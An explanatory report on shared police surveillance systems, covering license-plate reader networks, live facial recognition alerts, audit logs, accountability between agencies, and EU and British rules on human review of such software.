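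The benefit also depends on which permission agencies share. To find a stolen car with a known plate, they need only share the watchlist. When the car enters the next town, that town's cameras can alert its own officers, and no outside agency has to search the town's records. Finding a missing person may require searching those records too, because an earlier sighting could show which way the car went. Detectives looking for burglars whose plate they do not know need to search by the car's appearance or by time and place, which National Lookup does not permit. A nationwide search is therefore most useful for tracing a known car's past movements, which are also what a stalker wants to know.

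### Many feeds on one screen

Fusus, software from the police equipment company Axon, combines camera feeds from many organisations in a real-time crime center. Businesses can choose to share their own feeds with the police. NPR reports that just over 100 American police agencies used Fusus in 2024, and that Axon says the number has since more than doubled.

Police value the software's speed. Benjamin Weir, a captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could use 40 separate systems, but that doing so would slow them down. In Greenville County, South Carolina, the software combined city video with license plate records to help police find a man who had shot an officer.

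A business that joins a Fusus programme can usually either register its cameras, so that police know whom to ask for a recording, or connect them, so that police can watch live. An owner who registers cameras can still refuse a particular request. An owner who connects them gives up that decision unless they have limited police access, for instance to emergencies. In both cases the owner gives consent on behalf of the business, although the people filmed are its customers and staff.

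Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the effort of following someone once restrained the police. Officers had to sit outside a house or walk behind a person, so they had to decide whether it was worth it. A supervisor can replace some of that restraint by giving each analyst only the permissions the job requires, but a platform designed to save officers from opening 40 systems makes it tempting to give everyone access to everything.

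The women whose partners tracked them with plate readers had done nothing to attract police attention. Michelle Iezzi, a police official in Montgomery County, Maryland, told NPR that the police look only at people who are committing crimes, which may describe most searches but not these.

### Alerts sent to officers' phones in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, has more than 200 facial recognition cameras in New Orleans. When its software found a possible match, an app alerted patrol officers directly on their phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation published that May.

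Bolts reports that the nonprofit, Project NOLA, buys and places the cameras, maintains the database of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on a university campus. Officers could therefore receive an alert even though no one in their department had put the person on the watchlist or checked the match. Public-records laws do not apply to Project NOLA, as Biometric Update notes, so residents could not use them to find out whom it was looking for.

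The city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after learning that some officers had downloaded the app, according to ALT 92.3, a local radio station. The suspension first covered the district that includes the French Quarter, then the whole city a few weeks later. City rules allowed facial recognition only on still images, required police to report each use to the council and barred them from soliciting alerts from outside providers, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local anti-crime group. The ACLU of Louisiana said the arrangement had broken those rules. Kirkpatrick told NPR that she would not allow live alerts until the police were "clearly within the law" (Michigan Public, 2025).

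A few weeks after the suspension, ten men escaped from the city's jail. The Metropolitan Crime Commission says Project NOLA located two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the news going out. This is the best argument for the network, because it shows that live facial recognition can help in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for sending alerts to every officer's phone, since the automatic alerts had already stopped and someone presumably passed on the information another way.

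Agaro (2025) explains in *Project Dystopia* that the council then considered an ordinance that would have authorised the system, including alerts about people on predetermined lists. The council postponed the vote several times, and the proposal stalled. According to Biometric Update, Project NOLA had reopened its network to the police by December 2025, but live alerts remained suspended. The city had withdrawn one permission, but the cameras and the private watchlist stayed in place.

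ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own live system without Project NOLA. Residents could then request records, and the council could set rules for the watchlist. But the police would also gain permanent control of a technology the city had decided not to give them.

### Intelligence services and the shared feed

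The New York Times reported in 2019 that video from ECU-911, Ecuador's emergency camera network, went to the country's domestic intelligence service as well as to the police. The intelligence service had a record of following and intimidating the government's opponents. In Quito, about 30 police officers at a time were checking more than 800 cameras, or roughly 27 each.

So few people watched the feed that someone robbed in front of a camera could not count on anyone seeing it. But an intelligence officer could follow a known critic by watching only the cameras near that person's home. The same feed can therefore work well for political surveillance even when it is nearly useless for noticing crimes.

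The authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data from checkpoints, cameras and phones with information that officials gathered on visits to people's homes. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the police app that connects to the platform. The platform flagged people for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding their neighbours or carrying a phone registered to somebody else.

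The platform then sent local officials orders to investigate the people it had flagged and report back through the app, which also scored them on how well they completed their tasks. According to a leaked government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in part of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", their name for the internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

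RATP's operators passed on fewer than 1% of their correct alerts, and nobody punished them for not passing on the rest. The Chinese system also involved people at every stage, but an official who judged a neighbour's electricity bill harmless had to explain that decision to a superior. Recording what people do with alerts can therefore make them less willing to reject one if their superiors treat every rejection as a failure.

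### How an audit log works

An audit log records who viewed, searched or received what, when, and the reason they gave. The French decree required organisations to log each time someone consulted or passed on the software's data and to keep the logs for 12 months. Flock's system permanently stores each search in the records of every agency whose cameras the search covered. A supervisor can compare the entries with an officer's cases and ask, for example, why a traffic officer looked up the same car every evening.

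That comparison needs a reason specific enough to check. Flock introduced a filter in June 2025 to block searches for forbidden purposes, but officers found they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" and still search, according to the ACLU. The company later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, which prevents nonsense entries but makes a false reason look the same as a true one. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times, giving reasons such as a missing child and a drug investigation, both of which a menu would have accepted.

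Vague search reasons can make random checks much less likely to catch misuse. Suppose an officer looks up a former partner 50 times in a year and a supervisor checks 1% of all searches at random. The chance that the supervisor checks at least one of the 50 is about 40%. If the stated reasons are so vague that the supervisor recognises only one in ten of the improper searches they check, the chance of catching the officer falls to about 5%.

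A case number is better than a stated reason because someone can look up the case and see whether it involves the car being searched for. Flock made case numbers optional in 2025 and says it will require them for all police searches by the end of 2026. Officers will be able to skip this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, so the requirement works only if a person or software checks the search against the case.

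The log also fails if 20 people share one login, because a supervisor may find an obviously improper search and still not know who made it. In August 2026, Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. This makes sharing an account harder, though colleagues can still use a computer that someone has left unlocked. The Comité d’évaluation lists what appear to be personal logins among the improvements Cannes made after its film festival.

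In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names and the plates they searched for from the logs that agencies receive about outside searches of their cameras. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations, according to a police reply quoted in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, an article on the campaign website Have I Been Flocked. The concern is reasonable, since a published log could warn a suspect that detectives are looking for their car. But an agency that shares its cameras can no longer tell from this log if an officer in another state keeps searching for the same woman's car, and has to trust the officer's own department to notice. Flock could have hidden the details from the public and still shown them to the agency that owns the cameras, or replaced each name and plate with a consistent code.

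Changes to sharing settings need a log too, because a log of searches can show that outsiders used the cameras but not who gave them access. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* reports that some Californian agencies' cameras were open to out-of-state police in 2025, and that Flock said limits in its earlier logging sometimes made it impossible to establish why. Flock Safety now records changes to these settings.

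Few supervisors have time to read thousands of entries, so Flock has developed software called Audit Assistance that flags unusual searches for an administrator. More than a third of its customers had adopted it by August 2026, and the company will require all its police customers to use it by the end of the year. Langley says the software's reviews have been associated with several arrests of officers. The ACLU objects that nobody has independently tested the tool, so it could be catching 5% or 95% of the officers who misuse the system.

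Audit Assistance is also an alert system, so it has the same base-rate problem as the cameras. If one search in 10,000 is improper, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of proper searches will produce at least 100 false alarms for every real case of misuse. Flock also plans to suspend an account automatically if its activity looks abnormal enough, and to keep it suspended until an administrator reviews it. This could stop a stalker quickly, but it could also lock out a detective making dozens of unusual searches for a missing child.

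## Who answers when agencies share alerts

When one police force keeps the watchlist, runs the cameras, checks the alerts and makes the stops, a person it wrongly stops knows whom to hold responsible. Sharing alerts divides those jobs between organisations, and each can then truthfully blame another for the mistake.

The FBI distributes a watchlist called Immigration Violator to American police forces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency responsible for deportations, decides who is on it. The list includes people whom the United States has already deported for serious crimes and people for whom ICE agents have issued administrative warrants, which do not need a judge's approval. EFF found that police forces with Flock plate readers can subscribe to the list from a menu.

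| Task | Who does it | What they do not see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and removing entries | ICE | Whether a camera has found the car |
| Distributing the list | FBI | Alerts that local police receive |
| Comparing passing cars with the list | Flock's software, using police cameras | Whether an entry is still correct |
| Checking the alert and stopping the car | Local police | The entry itself |

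Only ICE can correct an entry, so officers who discover at the roadside that one is wrong cannot fix it themselves. Flock says ICE receives no alert, so ICE learns of a sighting only if local police contact it.

Local police remain responsible because they chose to subscribe to the list. Police in Sparks, Nevada, prohibit the use of their plate readers for immigration enforcement, but records obtained by EFF show that they use the list. They might want it only to find people convicted of violent crimes, but they would still receive alerts about everyone else on it.

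Sending an alert to several organisations could also make each of them less likely to act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

No published case seems to show several agencies neglecting a shared alert because each expected another to respond. Such cases would be hard to find, since agencies seldom record why they did nothing. The documented failures are slightly different because police did respond. The sergeant who stopped Denise Green assumed that his colleagues had checked her plate, and police in Baltimore County responded to an alert that had been cancelled.

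### How the Border Patrol kept its alerts out of police reports

A driver can ask who made a watchlist entry only if the police admit there was an alert. In a US Border Patrol programme, local police sometimes concealed the alerts. Tau and Burke (2025) reconstructed the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, using court documents, police group chats and interviews with eight former officials.

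Cameras, some of them hidden in orange traffic barrels, photograph number plates near the Mexican and Canadian borders and well inland. Software looks for unusual journeys, such as a quick trip to the border region and back, and flags the vehicle for a person to inspect. Agents may then tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence that lets them stop the driver. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the traffic offence walls off the real reason. Journalists investigating the practice could not find out exactly how the software defines an unusual journey.

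In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man. He had spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border before driving to a business meeting with a colleague. The deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped him, later testified that the Texas traffic code offered "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

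In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. The officer found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer, a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico, said the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually gave up trying to seize the cash and the vehicle. The company's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

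Babb testified that his written reports typically described such a tip only as "subsequent to prior knowledge". He had deleted a group chat with federal agents from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden plate readers.

Leaving out the alert makes it harder for a court to examine the search. The Supreme Court ruled in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic offence can justify a stop whatever the officer's real motive, so police do not need the tip to defend the stop itself. But in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court ruled that police may not prolong a traffic stop to investigate other crimes without reasonable suspicion. A judge can consider whether an overnight trip provides that suspicion only if somebody reveals that the trip was the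 reason.

A court that knew about the alert could also ask how often such alerts are right. Estimates vary widely. One former agent said the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another area knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which would mean that about 10% of alerts are right. None of these accounts includes a count of stops. An experienced agent watching one smuggling route might well do much better than a deputy acting on every tip.

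Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, said that federal law, constitutional protections and a strict policy framework governed its use of plate readers. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. Smugglers who knew which journeys the software flagged could avoid them, so the agency has a good reason to keep the pattern secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the existence of an alert from a judge.

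Federal money also makes it less clear whom the deputies are working for. Operation Stonegarden, a federal grant programme, pays for plate readers and for the overtime of local officers who work on Border Patrol priorities. It gave out $342 million over four fiscal years, and Congress has allocated another $450 million for the next four. Voters can remove a sheriff whose deputies stop innocent drivers, but not the federal agency that may have requested the stops and covered part of the deputies' pay.

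### The French fine that named only the operator

A record may leave out software for reasons other than concealment. SNCF's only report from the French trial, on the tunnel trespasser, named only the operator. The Comité d'évaluation explains that this was because a human had made the detection. After receiving the alert, the operator watched the offence on live video and called the railway's security staff.

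That answers the question of guilt well, because the operator saw someone in a forbidden tunnel and could say so in court even if the alert was unreliable. But in Schott's case, the traffic offence was not why the deputies searched his car.

The explanation is less convincing for how railway staff caught the trespasser, because the operator was following up an alert. A person who received a fine could not learn from the form that software had been involved, even if the software flagged some kinds of passenger more often than others. SNCF's system logged which user had dealt with each alert, so the information existed for anyone who knew to ask, but it would have been simpler to state on the form that software was involved.

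### Three ways into Washington's cameras

Sharing can also give an agency data it could not easily collect itself. The Border Patrol mainly works within 100 miles of the border, but Tau and Burke found that for a time it had access through Flock to at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states. Some of those states restrict how their own police may help with immigration enforcement.

Washington's Keep Washington Working law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, draws on records requests to 48 law enforcement agencies that used Flock. It identifies three routes by which immigration agents could obtain the agencies' Flock data.

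| Route | How it works | What the 2025 records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | A local agency gives the Border Patrol direct access | At least 8 agencies did this |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searches without the local agency's explicit authorisation | At least 10 agencies |
| Side door | A local officer searches on behalf of federal agents | A Yakima County user ran two searches labelled "ICE" across 89 networks, and officers in other states ran thousands of similar searches |

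The Border Patrol searched the records of at least 17 agencies: the ten "back door" agencies, six of the eight that had given direct access, and the Yakima County sheriff's office, whose sharing settings the researchers had not yet received. The other two agencies that had given direct access had not released their logs.

The researchers could not establish how the Border Patrol gained back-door access to local police cameras. Local police might have joined Flock's nationwide search by ticking one box, without realising that this gave the Border Patrol access. Alternatively, Flock might have given the Border Patrol access to the whole network. The Border Patrol also searched police cameras in Renton and Prosser, even though police there had no federal or out-of-state agencies on their sharing lists.

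Police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known about the searches until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight agencies that had given the Border Patrol direct access. Someone in each department presumably approved that access, but the officials who had to answer for it seem not to have known.

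Flock Safety said in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that the study contained many inaccuracies and that the researchers had not contacted the company. It said customers had complete control over sharing and that it never shared their data without their "knowledge or permission". It also pointed to its new limits on federal users and its search filters.

Flock and the police officials could both be giving honest accounts if a department can grant access without understanding what it has granted. In that case, a ticked box is weak evidence that the police meant to let federal agents in. Local police also had some excuse for their confusion, because Flock had, by its own admission, "communicated poorly" about an earlier pilot programme with CBP.

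Some of the searches may have been lawful. Federal agents also investigate drug smuggling and human trafficking, and the Border Patrol gave "narcotics trafficking" as the reason for some searches. Other searches had vague reasons, such as "targeting", that didn't show whether the agents were looking for a trafficker or for someone who had overstayed a visa.

Logs from Springfield, Massachusetts, give a better idea of how common immigration searches are. Outside agencies searched the city's plate records more than 9 million times between January 2024 and early December 2025, according to a review for the ACLU of Massachusetts, *Flock data from Springfield show why we need clear, enforceable state guardrails* (Crockford and Pattichis, 2026). Texas police alone ran more than 1.8 million of these searches. For nearly 1,500 searches between January 2024 and August 2026, the reason entered was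 immigration or a federal agency that enforces immigration law.

That is fewer than one search in 6,000. The true proportion could be higher, since the count omits any immigration search that an officer labelled "investigation". It could also be lower, because officers often named Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE that also pursues traffickers and child abusers. The same logs contain more than 180 searches connected with protests or political rallies.

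### The search for a woman who had an abortion

On 9 May 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches for a woman's car and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered the previous week on 17,684 cameras, and the second a month on 83,345 cameras belonging to 6,809 networks. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* first reported that some of the cameras were in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

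The sheriff, Adam King, said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock said she was a missing person, not a suspect, and called the coverage "clickbait-driven".

The sheriff's own files contradict much of this account. EFF obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner had reported the abortion about two weeks after it happened. Deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her and learned that the law did not allow it. She came to the sheriff's office a week later to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him over the assault.

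The sergeant gave his explanation in June, after the story had become a national controversy. He wrote that officers at the house had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He may have believed this, since he was not at the house and the partner did turn out to be a plausible danger to her. But the lead detective's sworn account mentions no blood, and the sergeant did not explain why he had given an abortion as his reason for searching.

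Flock has said it knows of no credible case in which its technology helped to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare. The Johnson County case doesn't disprove that, because prosecutors never charged the woman involved. But the deputies had asked whether she could be charged, and the answer might have been different under another state's law.

The search also shows how sharing makes it harder for the people affected to hold the searching agency to account. Police cameras in Prosser, Washington, were among those searched. Residents there cannot vote out a Texas sheriff, and if they complain to their own police, they are complaining to a department that took no part in the decision to search for her.

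### Does sharing expose misuse?

Supporters of shared networks can reasonably reply that much of this evidence came from the networks' own logs. The sergeant searched thousands of networks, so the entry also appeared in other agencies' logs, including one that Prosser police released. If he had searched only his own county's cameras, the entry might never have left the sheriff's office. The Yakima County searches labelled "ICE" also appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Even if a police force refuses to release its own log, it may not be able to stop all its partners from releasing theirs.

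Thousands of partner agencies could have noticed the word "abortion" and asked Johnson County about it, but none is known to have done so before journalists did. Each may have assumed that another agency was watching for misuse, though a simpler explanation is that hardly any of them looked.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found evidence that some cities do not check their Flock logs. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run a report from its logs, so it had no records to release. Five other cities refused to release reports about searches by outside agencies, arguing that the reports were not public records because staff had not reviewed them, an argument that would let a police force keep its log secret by never reading it.

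The number of searches only partly excuses a failure to check them. Reading Springfield's 9 million entries at one per second would take 2,500 hours, but searching them for a word such as "abortion" takes moments. Such a keyword search works only if officers enter their real reasons.

Logs also don't record what officers share outside the platform. The Texas deputies and federal agents exchanged tips on WhatsApp, and one participant had turned on disappearing messages. Outsiders learned of the chats because Schott sued and a Texas county released more than 70 pages of messages. In Washington, HSI agents emailed groups of local officers to ask for searches. Cutting off an agency's account may therefore move some requests to channels that leave less of a record.

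### Which remedies have changed anything

Legal limits on sharing can change practice, especially when officials are willing to sue, as California's law on plate readers, SB 34, shows. The Marin County sheriff agreed in a settlement to stop sharing plate data outside the state, according to EFF. San Diego police stopped after the attorney general's office told them they were probably breaking the law, according to KPBS's *SDPD stops sharing data from controversial surveillance program* (2025). Escondido had argued that the law let it share data with police in other states because they were "public agencies", but it also changed its practice, according to inewsource (2025).

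El Cajon, near San Diego, did not, and its police chief, Jeremiah Larson, told KPBS (2025) that the attorney general would have acted by then if he felt strongly about the matter. The attorney general sued on 3 October 2025, accusing the city's police of sharing data with agencies in more than two dozen states (CalMatters, 2025). The case was still in court in late October 2026 (Coffey, 2026, *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*). Warnings worked on departments willing to accept the state's reading of the law, but a department that disagreed could contest it for more than a year.

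Constitutional challenges to warrantless searches of license plate data have had mixed results. In autumn 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that an officer had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching a nationwide plate database without a warrant (Gougherty, 2026, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*). At about the same time, a California judge dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches of San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers. The California judge applied the state's constitution and followed an earlier ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). A warrant requirement would make officers justify a search to a judge beforehand, but neither ruling settles whether police elsewhere need a warrant.

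Changing the sharing settings is quicker than going to court. In early 2026, Springfield police limited access mainly to agencies in Massachusetts and nearby states. Crockford and Pattichis report that nationwide searches of the city's data stopped around February and that searches mentioning immigration fell sharply. Some officers may have just stopped using the word. Police still ran 243 searches in 2026 that referred to HSI, and the Postal Inspection Service, a federal police force, was still searching in October. Springfield could reverse the change at any time, since no law requires the limits.

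The Washington records also suggest that sharing only with in-state agencies helps prevent immigration-related searches but is not enough to stop them. Olympia and Mount Vernon limited sharing this way, and the researchers found no such searches in their logs. Lynnwood's list also had only in-state agencies, but its logs contained immigration-related searches.

More than 40 Massachusetts cities have cut ties with Flock altogether. Removing its cameras prevents a city's new records from being misused, but the city loses their help in finding stolen cars and missing people. Its residents still pass cameras in neighbouring towns, whose police are accountable to other authorities.

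The Washington study may have had a faster effect than any other remedy. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood changed their programmes within about a week of hearing from the researchers. But the researchers depended on public-records requests and received records from only 35 of the 48 agencies. An auditor with a legal right to see the logs would not need an agency's cooperation, and could compare the logs with the sharing settings before residents or journalists found a problem.

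Telling defendants about alerts would help courts examine individual stops, but it would not reach many of the people affected. Schott was never a defendant. He learned about the Border Patrol's role by bringing his own lawsuit, and most drivers would not have the time or money to do that. Even someone facing trial might learn nothing if prosecutors dropped the case to protect the programme. Requiring officers to record the source of an alert in every stop report, and letting the driver see it, would cover both the people police release and those they charge.

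European Union law tries to stop organisations from blaming each other. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who is responsible for what, but a person can exercise their data rights against any of them. If several share responsibility for unlawful processing that harms someone, that person can claim full compensation from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares.

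Police work generally falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which also requires joint controllers to divide their duties. Under the directive, a force that has passed on incorrect data must tell the recipients without delay. That rule could prevent some stops based on outdated watchlists, but only if the force that made the entry notices the mistake.

However, joint responsibility may not apply when one force sends an alert and another independently decides how to respond. The two may then be separate controllers, which would again leave the person stopped to work out which force made the mistake. No European study comparable to the Washington one seems to have tested whether these rules make police forces answer for the alerts they share.

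## Rules and working methods for human review

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including live facial recognition and several kinds of police and border software. But it largely leaves the working methods to the organisations that make and use these systems, and the evidence for some methods is much stronger than for others.

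### What a reviewer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For facial recognition, these might be a software company and a police force. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables reviewers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
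- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act requires each of these as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An operator who saw only the words "weapon detected", with no picture, could hardly interpret or reject the alert, so a system built that way would probably break the rule. These requirements help less when the system misses an event, because the operator then has no alert to override.

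For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that each should form their own judgement, although the Act does not forbid showing the second person the first one's answer.

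The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments can therefore drop the check for the organisations with the most power over the people they identify. This is defensible when an officer has seconds before somebody disappears into a crowd, but not when a detective is looking at last week's video. An exception based on the time available would fit that reasoning better than one based on the type of organisation.

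### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

Police who search stored images for a suspect's face must also generally request authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They must document every search in the case file. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of the system. That rule would have prohibited some of the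 American arrests described earlier. It might not have prevented those that followed a photo line-up, because police could have said they also had a witness.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
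| Ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as terrorist threats | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for remote biometric identification and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private company's older system falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after December 2027. A shop that installs facial recognition before then could use it for years without the two-person check, although data protection law would still apply. The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

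### Human primacy in France and the British plans

The French trial of video analytics had a principle of *primauté humaine*, or "human primacy". According to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), people had to keep the software under their control at all times, and its output alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

The French principle of human primacy limits the legal weight of an alert, while Article 14 concerns the reviewer's ability to question it. The SNCF operator who watched a trespasser in a tunnel on live video satisfied the French principle because the fine rested on what the operator saw. But an operator who glanced at the screen and agreed with the software would arguably satisfy it too.

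Britain is still working on its rules. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a law requiring the police to use facial recognition proportionately and where they have reason to think wanted people may be present. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The government also plans independent bias tests, a statutory code of practice for the police and another for businesses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies.

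The November announcement mentions a human check only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects "a real police officer" to make the final decision. British police already review alerts, so ministers may not have promised a check simply because they take the practice for granted. But a law could specify what the review must involve.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the law itself and which it would leave to the code. He had seen forces run live facial recognition in different ways. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government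 had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill.

Campaigners disagree about whether Britain should follow the EU's AI Act. The civil liberties group Liberty wants a law inspired by the Act, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against using the Act as a model, calling its safeguards vague at best and easy to get around at worst. The police exception to the two-person rule supports Statewatch's criticism, but Britain could adopt the features Liberty wants without the exception.

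### Can oversight rules make things worse?

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as noticing a bad recommendation and overriding it. He argues that the promise of a human check nevertheless reassures the public, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the reviewer can take the blame for a mistake that began with the software or with the decision to buy it.

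Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have a chance to review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Performance varies so much among reviewers that an agency cannot assume its own will do well. Untrained volunteers rejected 79% of even the most convincing false face matches in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, and staff in Baltimore County took only two minutes to cancel the alert about a bag of crisps. But the officers in London's early trials did much worse than the volunteers. This variation is a good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence, even if his general conclusion about reviewers is too pessimistic.

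Defenders of the AI Act can also point to its safeguards beyond human oversight. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met them. A provider could not make an inaccurate system lawful just by adding a reviewer. This answers Green in principle, but it depends on regulators enforcing the other requirements.

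Even an imperfect rule arguably helps people who are wronged. San Francisco police trained officers to confirm a plate before a stop, which made it harder to defend stopping Denise Green without confirming hers. An agency with no such rule could have argued that trusting the camera was reasonable.

It is difficult to test whether the promise of human review makes governments buy worse systems, because nobody knows what they would have bought without it. The Metropolitan Police cite their trained reviewers when defending facial recognition, but better software, thresholds and watchlists account for nearly all of the fall in false alerts.

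### Who must counter automation bias, and how to prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find that it places the duty on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how far people rely on a machine. In Cannes, for example, a software company could not have assigned a second officer to check the city's 37,194 alarms.

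Laux and Ruschemeier read Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if reviewers must have the "necessary" competence and support, deployers must also help them resist automation bias. This reading is plausible, but a court could reject it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty with just a warning in the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to check whether their measures work. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), supports their concern. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from a machine, but no less likely to miss problems the machine had not flagged. So a reviewer who knows about the bias may still miss what the software misses.

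Proving in court that automation bias caused a mistake would be hard. People make mistakes for many reasons, so a single decision rarely proves anything. Repeating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records and working conditions. An expert could, for example, check time stamps to see whether an operator had approved alerts too quickly to have looked at them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly finds that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to oversight requirements.

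Approval rates can be strong evidence of poor review or almost none, depending on how often the software is wrong. Suppose an operator approves 50 alerts in a row. If 0.5% of alerts are false, as the Metropolitan Police reported for 2024–25, there is a 78% chance that all 50 were correct (0.995 to the power of 50), so a perfect reviewer would usually have approved them all too. If a quarter are false, as at RATP during the Olympics, the chance is less than one in a million, so the operator has almost certainly approved some false alarms. An expert would still have to show that the operator did so because they trusted the machine.

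A court must also know what the right decision would have been, which can be hard to determine. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring, where a software company, an employer and a judge may all define fairness differently. The problem is smaller for face matches, since the person in the picture either is or is not the one on the watchlist, and much greater for a message that might be a threat or a joke.

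Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act warns reviewers about trusting a machine too much but not about trusting it too little, so a provider might design a system that encourages them to reject its output. This would protect human independence, but the resulting errors would still harm people. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on both problems.

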